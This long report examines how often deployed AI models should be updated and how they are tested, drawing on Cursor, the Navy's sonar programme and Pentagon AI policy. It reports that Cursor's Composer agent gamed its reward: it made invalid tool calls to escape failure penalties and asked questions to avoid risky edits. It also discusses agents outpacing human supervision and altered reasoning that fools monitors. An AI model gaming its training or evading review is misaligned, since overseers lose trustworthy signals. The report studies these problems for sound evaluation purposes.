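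Han and colleagues had more success using Love reactions as a test. Their program for predicting these reactions scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in live trials. But the program was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they recommend using it only alongside checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates its models much faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

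0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next step of training took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made, Jain reports. Multiplied together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to reject.

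Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In March 2026 Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. Users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, though the researchers give no margins of error.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and corrected the reward.

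Elsewhere, the clearest gains come from narrow tasks with measurable outcomes. *SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day trial in two Chinese provinces of a system that ranks sales leads and learns from which leads buy. Sales rose by 4.7% in one province, a barely statistically significant increase, and by 8.7% in the other. *AIGQ* (2026) found that daily updates from users' clicks improved search suggestions on the shopping site Taobao over ten days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that companies usually confine such learning to one small component and try each new version on a small share of traffic.

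Results for conversation are more mixed. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model using users' follow-up messages, such as "I said YES or NO only". The method compares the probabilities the model assigned to each word of its answer before and after seeing the follow-up, and trains it towards the second set. After training on 14,000 real conversations, an eight-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark. A smaller one improved on some but became slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that a different way of using such messages helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

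Both groups trained on fixed collections of conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from fixed data. It predicts much larger gains from continuous learning but does not test that prediction.

Kongsilp tested this in simulation by training small models every night for up to a year on a shopping task. When the program that chose the examples counted polite thanks as success, three of five models collapsed. With more careful selection, four of five stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but by day 60 they were no better than models that judged their own work. The selected examples were still accurate, but there were too few. Larger models may hold up better, but a ten-day product trial would not reveal this kind of decline.

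### How fast should a model learn from its users?

The case for frequent updates is strongest at Cursor. Feedback on an old version may concern answers that the new one no longer gives, so frequent releases produce more useful data. Real programmers are also hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues argue that users trying to get work done are harder to fool than an automated test, so each attempt by the model to cheat reveals a flaw that staff can fix. This argument is only partly convincing, because the drop in edits was not penalised and Cursor found it through monitoring.

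Cursor has advantages that the hospital and its developer lack. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds and can undo a bad one. Cursor also trains the model and runs the editor, so it doesn't need another company to agree on when to update. The hospital may wait weeks to learn that a label was wrong, and its cycle of testing and gradual release takes ten weeks. A developer that released a version every five hours could produce 336 in that time. The hospital handles 2,000 messages a day, so it would see about 420 under each version. Even if none of those went wrong, the version's true failure rate could be as high as 0.7%.

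Slow revision also does harm. A known fault may remain in the model for months, and a large update combines many changes, which makes a regression harder to trace, as with GPT-4o. The developer should therefore keep reviewed updates as small as testing resources allow and tell the hospital what each one contains.

The hospital and the developer can collect feedback every day without updating the assistant's weights every day. Staff can correct instructions, guidelines and filters within hours, after running the test suite. A nurse who sends a draft unchanged may not have read it, so for training the hospital should send labels that two clinicians have confirmed. The developer can train on these in batches and offer the result as a new version, and the hospital can keep using the old one until it has finished its tests.

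## What submarine sonar upgrades show about a fixed revision cycle

Cursor could release a new model every five hours, and the hospital needs ten weeks for each update. Another approach is to set the dates first and fit the changes to them. The US Navy has updated its submarines' sonar this way since the late 1990s, in a programme called Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI). The programme's managers, an internal review team and the Pentagon's independent test office have all written about it and disagree about how well it works. The Navy did not design A-RCI for systems that learn from data, so any lessons for the hospital's assistant are by analogy.

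### From custom processors to yearly builds

Submarines find one another mainly by listening. Johnson (2004), who was deputy manager of the A-RCI programme, recalls in *The A-RCI Process* that by the mid-1990s new Soviet submarines had become so quiet that the US Navy had lost its advantage. The Navy had little money for a conventional response. According to Acquisition Talk's *Risk taking, commercial tech, and the ARCI program with Bill Johnson* (2022), the research budget for undersea sonar had fallen by 70% after the Cold War, and a major sonar change took four to six years.

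A panel of experts reviewed the problem in September 1995. It found no quick fix and blamed the lack of progress on a lack of experimentation, according to Johnson's slides, *Change in Submarine Sonar*. The panel recommended a repeated cycle of "build-test-build" that would use recordings of real encounters and involve crews in testing prototypes. A December 1994 plan would have sent an improved sonar to sea in 2000. The Navy approved A-RCI in June 1996 and certified the first version in November 1997. The work went quickly partly because this version covered only the towed array, a long hose full of underwater microphones that a submarine pulls behind it.

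The Navy kept the existing sensors and replaced the central processors with commercial computers, according to *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System* (2003), by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Johnson's slides show that processing capacity rose about sevenfold between the 1997 and 2002 hardware, while the cost per unit of capacity fell about 60-fold. In the 2004 article, Johnson credits the programme with a sevenfold increase in the performance of the towed-array sensors. That is a much stronger claim, because extra computing power helps only if the software uses it to find more submarines.

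The Navy updates sonar software and hardware on separate schedules. It at first produced a new software version, called an Advanced Processing Build, every year, and chose new hardware every two years in what it calls a technology insertion. According to Kerr and Miller, the programme's manager and a consultant to it, testing new computers every year would cost too much, but the Navy can't wait much longer than two years because commercial parts typically stay on sale for only about 18 months. When the hardware changes, engineers adapt the middleware, a layer of software between the sonar programs and the computers, and can leave most of the sonar programs alone.

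Each submarine received only some of the builds. The Navy's rule was that a submarine should have an updated build when it left on deployment, typically every 18 months. It received new computers less often, every four to six years.

### One turn of the cycle

Jacobus, Yan and Barrett (2002), in *Information Management*, describe four rounds of evaluation, which they call steps. With the work before and after them, the cycle runs as follows:

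1. Submarine crews' representatives set priorities, such as better tracking in crowded waters.
2. The Navy surveys promising algorithms from companies, universities and its own laboratories (step 1).
3. Developers submit algorithms, and a group of peers compares them on the same recorded sea data, using the same measures. The peers decide which ones go forward (step 2).
4. An integrator combines the chosen algorithms into a build. Testers and experienced sonar operators try it ashore, mainly on recordings (step 3).
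5. A submarine takes the build to sea, where testers see how the crew uses it and collect new data (step 4).
6. The programme office integrates the build into the full sonar system, certifies it in separate tests and installs it on submarines. Data from their patrols helps to start the next round.

Jacobus and colleagues, whose laboratory ran some of these tests, prefer recordings to artificial data. In their experience, artificial data uncovers few problems and poorly predicts how a sonar algorithm will perform in use. Simulators add variety but put less strain on the system because they reproduce noise and lost signals poorly.

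A committee that was studying undersea weapons examined the cycle in the National Research Council's *Lessons of the Advanced Rapid COTS Insertion Process* (2000). It identified four uses of data from the sea:

- evaluating individual algorithms in the laboratory
- testing a whole build in the laboratory
- testing the build at sea before the fleet receives it
- learning from certified systems in operation

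The committee also drew three lessons. Operational testing must be adequate and realistic, because experience at sea had first suggested that the old sonars were underperforming. Engineers must understand the fundamental reasons why performance falls short. Senior leaders must get involved, because bureaucratic barriers fell only after an admiral raised concerns.

### Eight faults in the 1999 build

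Johnson presents the 1999 build as an early success. Developers started work on the package, which had more than a million lines of code, in January 1999. They finished laboratory evaluations in July and a sea test in November. USS Memphis deployed with the build in the summer of 2000, about 18 months after work began.

An internal review, *APB Step 3 Test, Evaluation, and Analysis Process* (Beasley, Colella and colleagues, 2000), describes the same tests less favourably. It found that testers had already seen five of the eight significant faults revealed by the sea test, either in that build or in the previous one, although the laboratory seemed to have given little warning. The testers had reported many of these faults to the programme offices and at weekly meetings, but few of the developers and specialist groups who could have helped attended those meetings.

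The build also kept changing during testing. It was incomplete on the first day, and the laboratory went through more than seven versions. Testers spent much of their time getting the system to run reliably instead of measuring how well it worked. Engineers repaired a fault in one signal-processing function, and the fault did not reappear in the laboratory, but at sea a software error prevented operators from turning the function on. The schedule had left no time to retest repairs before the sea test.

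Replaying recordings did not reveal every fault either. One fault, called washout, made traces on the display fade to white. Artificial data could reproduce it, but none of the recordings available for the new array triggered it. The laboratory couldn't test for another fault, in estimating the array's shape, because its equipment could not replay the submarine's navigation data. Similarly, a hospital that replays messages without their original guideline passages can't test for faults that depend on those passages.

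Beasley and colleagues recommended changing the build as little as possible during testing, training operators on it beforehand, and adding a period to find, fix and retest faults. Because time and staff were limited, they also advised the Navy to seriously consider making smaller changes from one build to the next.

### Builds that reached the fleet before their test results

The test office's main complaint was that the Navy installed new builds before it had finished testing them in realistic conditions. In 2005, DOT&E counted more than 30 submarines with versions that had not had adequate operational tests. The annual reports show how far the results lagged behind:

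| Build | Results of operational tests | Finding | The Navy's progress by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Tests ended September 2003 | Better than the old sonar, but missed some required levels | Three newer builds without an operational evaluation in 2004 |
| 2003 | Tests ended September 2006 | Some improvement, but not effective against diesel submarines or for avoiding mines | Installing the 2004 and 2005 builds |
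| 2007 | Tests ended October 2010 | Similar to earlier builds | Installing the 2009 build |
| 2009 | Report in November 2012 | Performance unchanged | About to test the 2011 build |
| 2013 | Report in June 2018 | Better than the 2011 build | Testing the 2015 build |
| 2017 and 2019 | None by the 2022 report | Too little data for even a preliminary assessment | Installing them since August 2019 and November 2020 |

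DOT&E pointed out in 2010 that tests of the 2007 build had ended too late to influence the 2009 or 2011 builds. The Navy tested the 2011 build from May 2013 to August 2014, and DOT&E submitted its report in November 2015. The fleet sent data back throughout, but the most realistic formal tests contributed little to the cycle.

In its 2004 report, DOT&E planned an operational test of every yearly build. A year later, it advised the Navy to start a new build only after completing testing and training for the last one. The Navy kept a fixed schedule but lengthened the interval, and by 2010 it was releasing new software every two years. The extra year did not solve the problem, probably because testers were waiting for submarines more than for software.

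In 2017, for example, the Navy scheduled a two-day test in crowded waters three times, but bad weather, unplanned repairs and a more urgent mission stopped it each time, according to DOT&E's 2017 report. The Navy never ran that test on the 2013 build. In its 2022 report, DOT&E again blamed late testing on a shortage of available submarines. Combining tests with fleet exercises had not helped much, since training usually took priority. Results for the 2003 build finally came because the submarine force set vessels aside for testing, according to DOT&E's 2006 report.

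### Did the new builds find more submarines?

The programme's best results come from Johnson's slides. Operators detected the target in 23% of runs with the old sonar, 49% with the 1998 build and 87% with the 2000 build. False alarms fell from 1.0 to 0.58 per run. When operators did detect a target, they detected and classified it 27 minutes sooner on average. The tests seem to have used recordings, because the length of the tape limited one of the measurements, according to a note in the slides. The slides do not give the number of runs or their difficulty.

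Tests at sea did not confirm improvements of that size. In its 2008 report, DOT&E accepted that A-RCI was better than the sonars it replaced, but found too little data to tell whether each yearly build improved on the last. Most of the performance requirements had also not changed since 1999, so a test against them could easily miss what a new feature was meant to improve.

Better software may also have gone unused. When the 2003 build failed to meet its requirements against diesel submarines, the Navy's analysis showed that the targets' signals had been in the data. The test office, DOT&E, concluded that operators had lacked the tools or training to find them. It said in its 2007 report that features of the 2004 build appeared "untapped" because of breakdowns or poor training.

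In the clearest comparison of two builds, in December 2016, the Navy played 60 recordings of foreign submarines through the 2011 and 2013 builds and had 20 fleet operators work with them. Operators detected and classified submarines faster with the newer build. DOT&E could not say how much this would matter in a real encounter, because a recording does not change when the crew decides to turn or slow down. A four-day test at sea the following month showed no loss of performance, but conditions differed too much from those in the earlier build's test to confirm a gain.

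In its final assessment, DOT&E judged the 2013 build better than its predecessor and effective against moderately quiet submarines. It recommended that the Navy continue these laboratory comparisons to supplement tests at sea.

The 2011 build shows why the Navy needs both. One of its active sonar modes had worked in developmental tests, but the software failed to detect contacts in a 2013 operational test. DOT&E reported that the earlier conditions had been too easy to expose the fault. Engineers wrote a fix and checked it in the laboratory by replaying recorded data, but it still needed another test at sea.

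### The case for keeping to the dates

Defenders of the programme argue that delay is also dangerous. If a build misses a submarine's departure, the crew may have to keep using the old software until the next deployment. Kerr and Miller add that without regular upgrades, a submarine with commercial equipment would soon be worse off than one with the old military sonar, because nobody would support the obsolete parts.

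Johnson defends the yearly date as a way to create urgency. The programme still required independent tests and a trial at sea before committing to deploy a build. The test office acknowledged in 2005 that the Navy was running several thorough developmental tests with good results. Johnson told Acquisition Talk that he went to sea with every release and gave extra credit in evaluations to staff who did the same. They learned about problems that better technology would not have solved, and the crews' support helped protect the programme from its critics.

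These arguments are strongest for submarines that still had the old sonar. The test office agreed that A-RCI was better than the old sonar, so those crews probably gained even from a build that hadn't been fully tested. Crews that already had the previous build had less to gain and still risked new faults. The 2007 build performed much like earlier ones and appeared to be less reliable.

Waiting for complete results would also have caused problems by delaying upgrades. Tests of the 2007 build ended in October 2010. If the Navy had started the next build only then and taken 18 months, as it did in 1999, the fleet would have received nothing new until about April 2012. A shortage of test submarines would have held up every improvement, including corrections to known faults. The test office's other 2005 proposal, to reserve a period each year for operational tests, dealt more directly with the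 cause of the delay.

The savings are less certain than the programme's supporters suggest. Johnson's slides compare spending in 1983–1993 with spending in 1996–2006. Contract records show a sixfold saving on development and production, but total budget allocations fell by about half. The Navy had much less money for sonar research in the second period, so spending may have fallen partly because it could no longer afford some of the work.

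### What the hospital could copy

The Navy's 2016 laboratory comparison, which measured what operators did with each build, is the easiest part for the hospital to copy. The hospital's replay test mainly compares what the models produce. The hospital could also give 20 nurses a set of recorded messages with drafts from either version, and measure how quickly they reply and how many emergencies they miss. It would still need a staged release, because a recorded patient can't answer a nurse's question, just as a recorded submarine can't respond to a turn.

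Those nurses should be typical of the people who will use the assistant. In one set of results on Johnson's slides, 13 specialists in acoustic intelligence recognised 76% of contacts, while 174 other operators recognised 25%. A trial with only the hospital's most enthusiastic nurses could be misleading in the same way as a sonar test with only the specialists. All the nurses in the trial should have some training on the new version first, or the hospital will partly be measuring how fast they learn it.

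A fixed schedule would help the hospital plan training and book staff for tests. The Navy's experience suggests reserving the testers before setting the date, because when tests and installations conflicted, the tests were delayed and the installations went ahead. The hospital could agree with the developer that a new version will be available for testing every six months, and use the release gate to decide whether patients receive it. A version that fails would wait for the next date, as long as the old one remains available.

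The hospital can copy only part of the Navy's use of competition. The Navy could compare several suppliers' algorithms for one function and put the best into the build, but the hospital can't take the part of one company's model that recognises chest pain and put it into another's. It can still compare whole models on the same private messages. A layer of the hospital's own software between the model and the records system, like the Navy's middleware, would make switching models easier.

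The Navy also had more power over its suppliers than the hospital has. It decided what went into each build and when each submarine received it. Under its separate contracts with the main contractor and a small supplier, neither received its award fee unless both succeeded. A large hospital group might negotiate a shared bonus that depends on results in its clinics, but a single hospital probably could not.

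The sonar programme and a hospital that rents a model both depend on commercial products that soon disappear from the market. Kerr and Miller learned early that regular replacement is a cost of using commercial technology and belongs in the programme's budget. The hospital likewise needs to budget for the tests, training and rewritten instructions that each model's retirement will require.

The committee's advice to understand failures at a fundamental level is harder to follow with a trained model, because even the developer may not be able to explain an error fully. Sonar engineers can use the physics of sound to work out why a signal faded and then correct the relevant stage of the processing.

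The hospital can arrange realistic tests much more easily than the Navy can. In 2017, the Navy tried and failed to obtain an advanced diesel submarine to test the 2013 build against. If one message in 200 is an emergency, a hospital that receives 2,000 messages a day gets about ten emergencies among them, and the nurses who can judge the assistant's labels are already at work.

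## Testing military AI that changes faster than planned upgrades

The Navy released new sonar software only every year or two, yet the results of its most realistic tests came too late to shape the next build. Military AI may change much faster. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, from 2018 to 2020. He recalled in a talk that the Air Force upgraded its battle-management software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. He expected AI updates to come within "hours and days", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

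Shanahan's reason was that an enemy adapts. If opponents learn how a model recognises tanks, they can disguise their tanks or feed the model false data. He thought that a model nobody updated during a conflict could become worse than no AI at all.

### Tests that take longer than the update

The Pentagon normally runs developmental tests, then an operational test with ordinary crews, then a staged release. This sequence saves money because a software crash costs less to fix in a laboratory than during an exercise with ships and aircraft. But this sequence works only if units receive the version that the crews tested.

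Suppose the developmental tests take two weeks, the operational test six and the report four. If upgrades come every two years, units can use the tested version for about 21 months after the report. If updates come every four weeks, units have received three newer versions by the time the report arrives. Each six-week operational test also overlaps with the next, so testers need a second set of crews and equipment. Faster computers would shorten the developmental tests but would barely shorten the operational ones.

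Shanahan suggested moving some testing into operational units, at least in wartime. Specially trained members of those units would wear a patch, as graduates of the Top Gun fighter school do, to show that they were qualified to test AI. Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory similarly said at a 2024 conference session that testers must repeat their work whenever the conditions of use change, possibly at speed and in the theatre of war (summarised in Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, 2024).

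A tester in the unit knows the local terrain and the enemy's latest tactics. To use that knowledge, the tester would need a regression suite, recent recorded inputs, a working copy of the old version and the authority to order a rollback. Even then, a small unit would see too few cases to measure rare errors. Its commander might also want the update badly enough to press the tester to approve it quickly.

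### The Software Acquisition Pathway

The Pentagon already has a purchasing route designed for frequent releases, the Software Acquisition Pathway, which dates from 2020. It has two phases, according to Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*:

1. In the planning phase, the programme office works out what users need and how to judge the software's value to them. It also writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and long-term support.
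2. In the execution phase, developers build a minimum viable product, the smallest version that users can put to work. They then add to it in short cycles, with users trying each release and commenting on it.

The test strategy explains how the programme will check each feature and show that the software works in operations, throughout its life. The Pentagon's testing policy encourages automated data collection and reusable test scripts, so that each release does not need a new set of tests.

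A military system also needs an authority to operate, a formal decision that its security risks are acceptable. Under a continuous authority to operate, officials approve the team's development process and monitoring, and the team can then release updates without a new approval each time. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the department is also testing AI agents that do some of the paperwork for these approvals. Because an authority to operate concerns security, it may not prevent the release of a new model that is as hard to hack as the old one but worse at telling an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

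### A targeting system and a flight planner

Lugo and Davis asked whether the pathway gives a programme office enough guidance to buy a system that learned from data. They used the example of a hypothetical targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals, and recommends targets to a human operator. It runs on computers near the front, where connections are unreliable. They compared it with a hypothetical conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, airspace rules and weather forecasts.

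They took both systems through the planning phase in five episodes, each about one kind of decision, using the pathway's instruction and related policies. They rated guidance as explicit if it gave a direct requirement, role or trigger for action, partial if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and absent if there was nothing useful. The targeting system received these ratings:

| Episode | Rating | What the guidance provides | What it leaves to the programme office |
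|---|---|---|---|
| Data and rights | Partial | Protection of sensitive data, and early planning for rights to use and modify it | Records of where training data came from, standards for labels, and the data a contractor must hand over for retraining |
| Testing | Explicit | A required test strategy, plus separate AI guidance on variable results and operating conditions | Finding the separate guidance and applying it |
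| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security checks throughout the system's life | Linking each release to the exact data, weights and settings behind it |
| Support after release | Partial | Monitoring, control of updates and rollback | How much drift should trigger retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles on accountability and human control | Which document or review must show that operators can intervene |

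The same guidance was generally sufficient for the flight planner in all five episodes. The tool's data come from established suppliers, and a human planner can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather.

The data rights gap could prevent an update. A programme may negotiate the right to reuse its training images but forget to require the labels or a record of which images trained which version. If it later changes contractors, the new contractor may be unable to retrain the model. Without a description of the training data, military testers also cannot tell whether the model was trained on their test images.

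The missing trigger for retraining is easier to supply. A programme could require a review if a model that normally finds 92% of vehicles finds fewer than 88% of those in 500 recently checked images. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or 1.2 points, so an unchanged model would fall that low by chance less than once in 1,000 checks. The right figures depend on the mission. Lugo and Davis worry that the core guidance does not require programmes to set any, so staff may treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip the tests it needs.

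They recommend adding an AI branch to the pathway, with a required annex on data and stated triggers for retraining, rollback and renewed approval. Their evidence is limited. One researcher, who has worked in defence acquisition, assigned all the ratings. The study also covers only written guidance for invented programmes, so it does not show whether real offices would fill the gaps themselves or ignore explicit rules. The comparison with the flight planner is still useful because it suggests that the gaps come from learned behaviour and not from the pathway's general looseness.

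### Pilots who switched off the winning moves

When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put an autonomous dogfighting program into a real aircraft, pilots reacted in a way that written guidance would not have predicted. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described the trials at the event where Shanahan spoke. The program had easily beaten a human pilot in simulation. In the real flights, an experienced test pilot sat in the aircraft and could disable the AI, take control and land. The pilots switched the program off and ended the test in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers in simulation.

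A pilot who switches off the AI may be preventing a crash or rejecting a sound move that no human would make. Engineers have to find out which before they revise the software, because a narrowly avoided crash calls for a change to the program, while a rejected sound move may call for more pilot training. Wallin's account shows that simulation missed a serious problem. It does not show how quickly the team solved it, because he did not say how engineers revised the software between flights or how often pilots intervened. He concluded that developers should involve operators long before the operational test.

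As in Bansal and colleagues' game, better software can make a worse team. Helmer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right 95% of the time but does worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time, because operators find it harder to correct. In a simple model,

team accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

where a is the system's own accuracy, c is the share of its errors that operators correct, and w is the share of its right answers that they wrongly overrule. Suppose operators overrule 2% of right answers from either system. If they correct 20% of the first system's errors and 80% of the second's, the results are

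0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 94.1%

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 96.2%

The values of c and w here are invented, and the real values are hard to measure. Helmer and colleagues note that programmes often assume, without testing, that a person will fix the machine's errors. Engineers can run an algorithm on millions of cases, but for most tests with people they can recruit tens of participants at best. If 30 operators each handle one difficult case without a serious error, the true error rate could still be about 10%. An update can change both c and w, so values measured with the old version may not apply to the new one.

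### Agents that help to command forces

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much confidence such testing can justify. Command and control is the work of setting a force's aims, assigning its units and adjusting the plan as events unfold.

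They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They then worked out what the practices take for granted about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
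| They can describe the system's inputs, actions and connections in advance | It chooses its own sources and tools as it works | It decides which ships' sensors to query and so shapes the picture that testers use to judge it |
| The system stays the same between tests and in use | It keeps memories, and early differences affect later steps | Two staffs give it the same problem and get different plans |
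| Tests of the parts say something about the whole | One agent's free text becomes another's input | Supply and strike plans are each sound but assume different timetables |
| A person can supervise it | It works faster than people can check | An officer approves nearly every recommendation, so the agent in effect decides |

The case in the second row makes pinning less useful. Suppose an agent maintains a map of nearby ships and passes its notes from one watch to the next. After a month, the notes contain guesses as well as observations, and the agent acts partly on those notes. Its behaviour may now differ from what the testers saw, but no rule requires a new test because its weights and software have not changed.

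Sampling also becomes harder. Testers often save time by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. An agent that manages units might propose moving a maintenance team between two support areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack starts. Both proposals move one unit, so a tester could put them in the same group and try only the first.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably in the field. They think testers could support four narrower claims, if the methods mature:

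- The agent is reliable in a stated role under stated conditions.
- Testers can recognise an unsafe series of steps even when the final answer looks right.
- Software checks certain dangerous actions against fixed rules before the agent can carry them out.
- Testers have measured how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs.

The third claim is probably the most useful for frequent updates, because the rules can stay the same when the model changes. For example, a separate program could block any order to move a protecting unit unless an officer has authorised it. The second claim is harder to automate. Language models can review the steps, but one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite found that changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the reviewers' false-positive rate by up to 90%.

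Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues treat approval as a continuing decision. Under their approach, a named owner is responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the test evidence expires under set conditions. For instance, an approval might lapse when the agent gains a new tool or has gone a month without a retest.

They tested no agents, so their conclusions rest mainly on reasoning about how agents work. Classified programmes may also have better methods than the published ones. They left the fourth group, human supervision, for later research. This is a large omission for anyone relying on their four claims, because the Pentagon's promises depend partly on officers being able to notice and reject a bad recommendation in time.

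### New models within 30 days

Current policy puts speed first. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The department made this a primary criterion for buying models. It also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The department wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

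Thirty days is less than half the ten weeks that the hospital needs for an update, but it is only a target, and new products have taken longer. Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI assistants, in early July. It arrived on 31 August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Adding a company's first product probably takes more work than updating one already there, so this delay is weak evidence of how quickly later versions will follow.

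A second policy gives the government control over updates. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directs national security agencies to use contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling or materially modifying AI systems that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would rule out most silent updates. But the memorandum does not define a material modification, which leaves companies even more room for judgement than Colorado's law does. It also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and includes plans for an AI test range.

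The two policies are compatible only if officials can test and approve a new version within the 30 days. They would have more time if vendors gave military testers each new version before its public release. The department could make this a condition of purchase.

### What vendors and testers can see

In May 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks. As Edwards (2026) describes it in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, the announcement covers what the companies will supply, but not whether they can see users' requests or the errors their models make.

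Rules are clearer for AI tools that help write software, in both unclassified and classified work. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a department instruction that took effect on 8 September requires vendors to guarantee that they will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train models outside the department. Vendors must also let officials audit the tools' use. Development teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A similar record for every targeting model would fill one of the gaps that Lugo and Davis found.

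Secrecy makes it harder for deployers and developers to share information about faults. The hospital can send its developer an invented message that reproduces a fault. A military unit may not be able to send even an invented example, because an enemy who saw which vehicles a model misses would learn how to hide. The department would then have to use vendor staff with security clearances or repair the fault itself.

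Testers also need information from the developer. The January strategy requires programmes to obtain interface documentation good enough for another company to connect a new component without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier to replace a model that fails a test, but testers still have to secure the training data and the developer's own test results in the contract.

### A smaller test office

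DOT&E, the test office that criticised the Navy's sonar builds, now has far fewer people. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require, which he said did not support the rapid deployment of the best systems (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days (Defense News, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

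In June 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. In February 2026, the testing office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a separate route for rapid prototyping and fielding, Defense News reports. Some of the testing office's staff feared that the armed services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

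The armed services still have their own test teams, but with less central oversight, the organisation that wants a system more often judges it. New plans for autonomous weapons could extend this. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says one task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would also give a proposed command for robotic systems its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers and users together should shorten the wait for results, which was the main weakness of the sonar programme, though it was an office independent of the Navy that reported this weakness.

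### How fast should military models change?

The sonar programme's defenders argued that delay is dangerous too, and their argument is stronger for AI if an enemy is already exploiting the old version's faults. Some problems appear only when soldiers use a system, so a programme that waits for complete evidence before fielding one may never collect it. The January strategy aims to gather users' feedback "within days not years" and issue corrections faster than an enemy can adapt.

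Shanahan wants faster updates but warned against using competition with China as a reason to cut testing short. He said systems would then fail on the battlefield, where the enemy will be trying to make them fail. Errors are also harder to trace to a particular version of a system in combat, because acting on a wrong recommendation may destroy the evidence that it was wrong, and a unit under fire has little time to write reports.

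Much of the disagreement disappears when each use is considered separately. Wallin worried that the Pentagon would slow itself down by treating personnel systems and weapons alike. For an assistant that drafts unclassified documents, 30 days is enough for a replay test and a small staged release, and the person who asked for the draft can read it before using it. For a targeting model, the programme could run the new version in shadow for longer and still respond to a new disguise within days by adding a warning or a filter, which takes less testing than new weights.

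The department's measures of success could discourage such caution. Its strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed for its leading AI projects, and under it future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions. Stopping a bad update reduces both deployment speed and use. Unless the department also counts missed targets, false alarms and justified rollbacks, a project could look worse because it tested properly.

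## Approving a range of updates in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If every retrained model needed one, a model with a known fault could stay in use while the company waited for a decision. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical AI, warns that such bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients. *AEGIS* counts more than 1,500 machine-learning devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, and reports that manufacturers generally lock the models after authorisation rather than update them.

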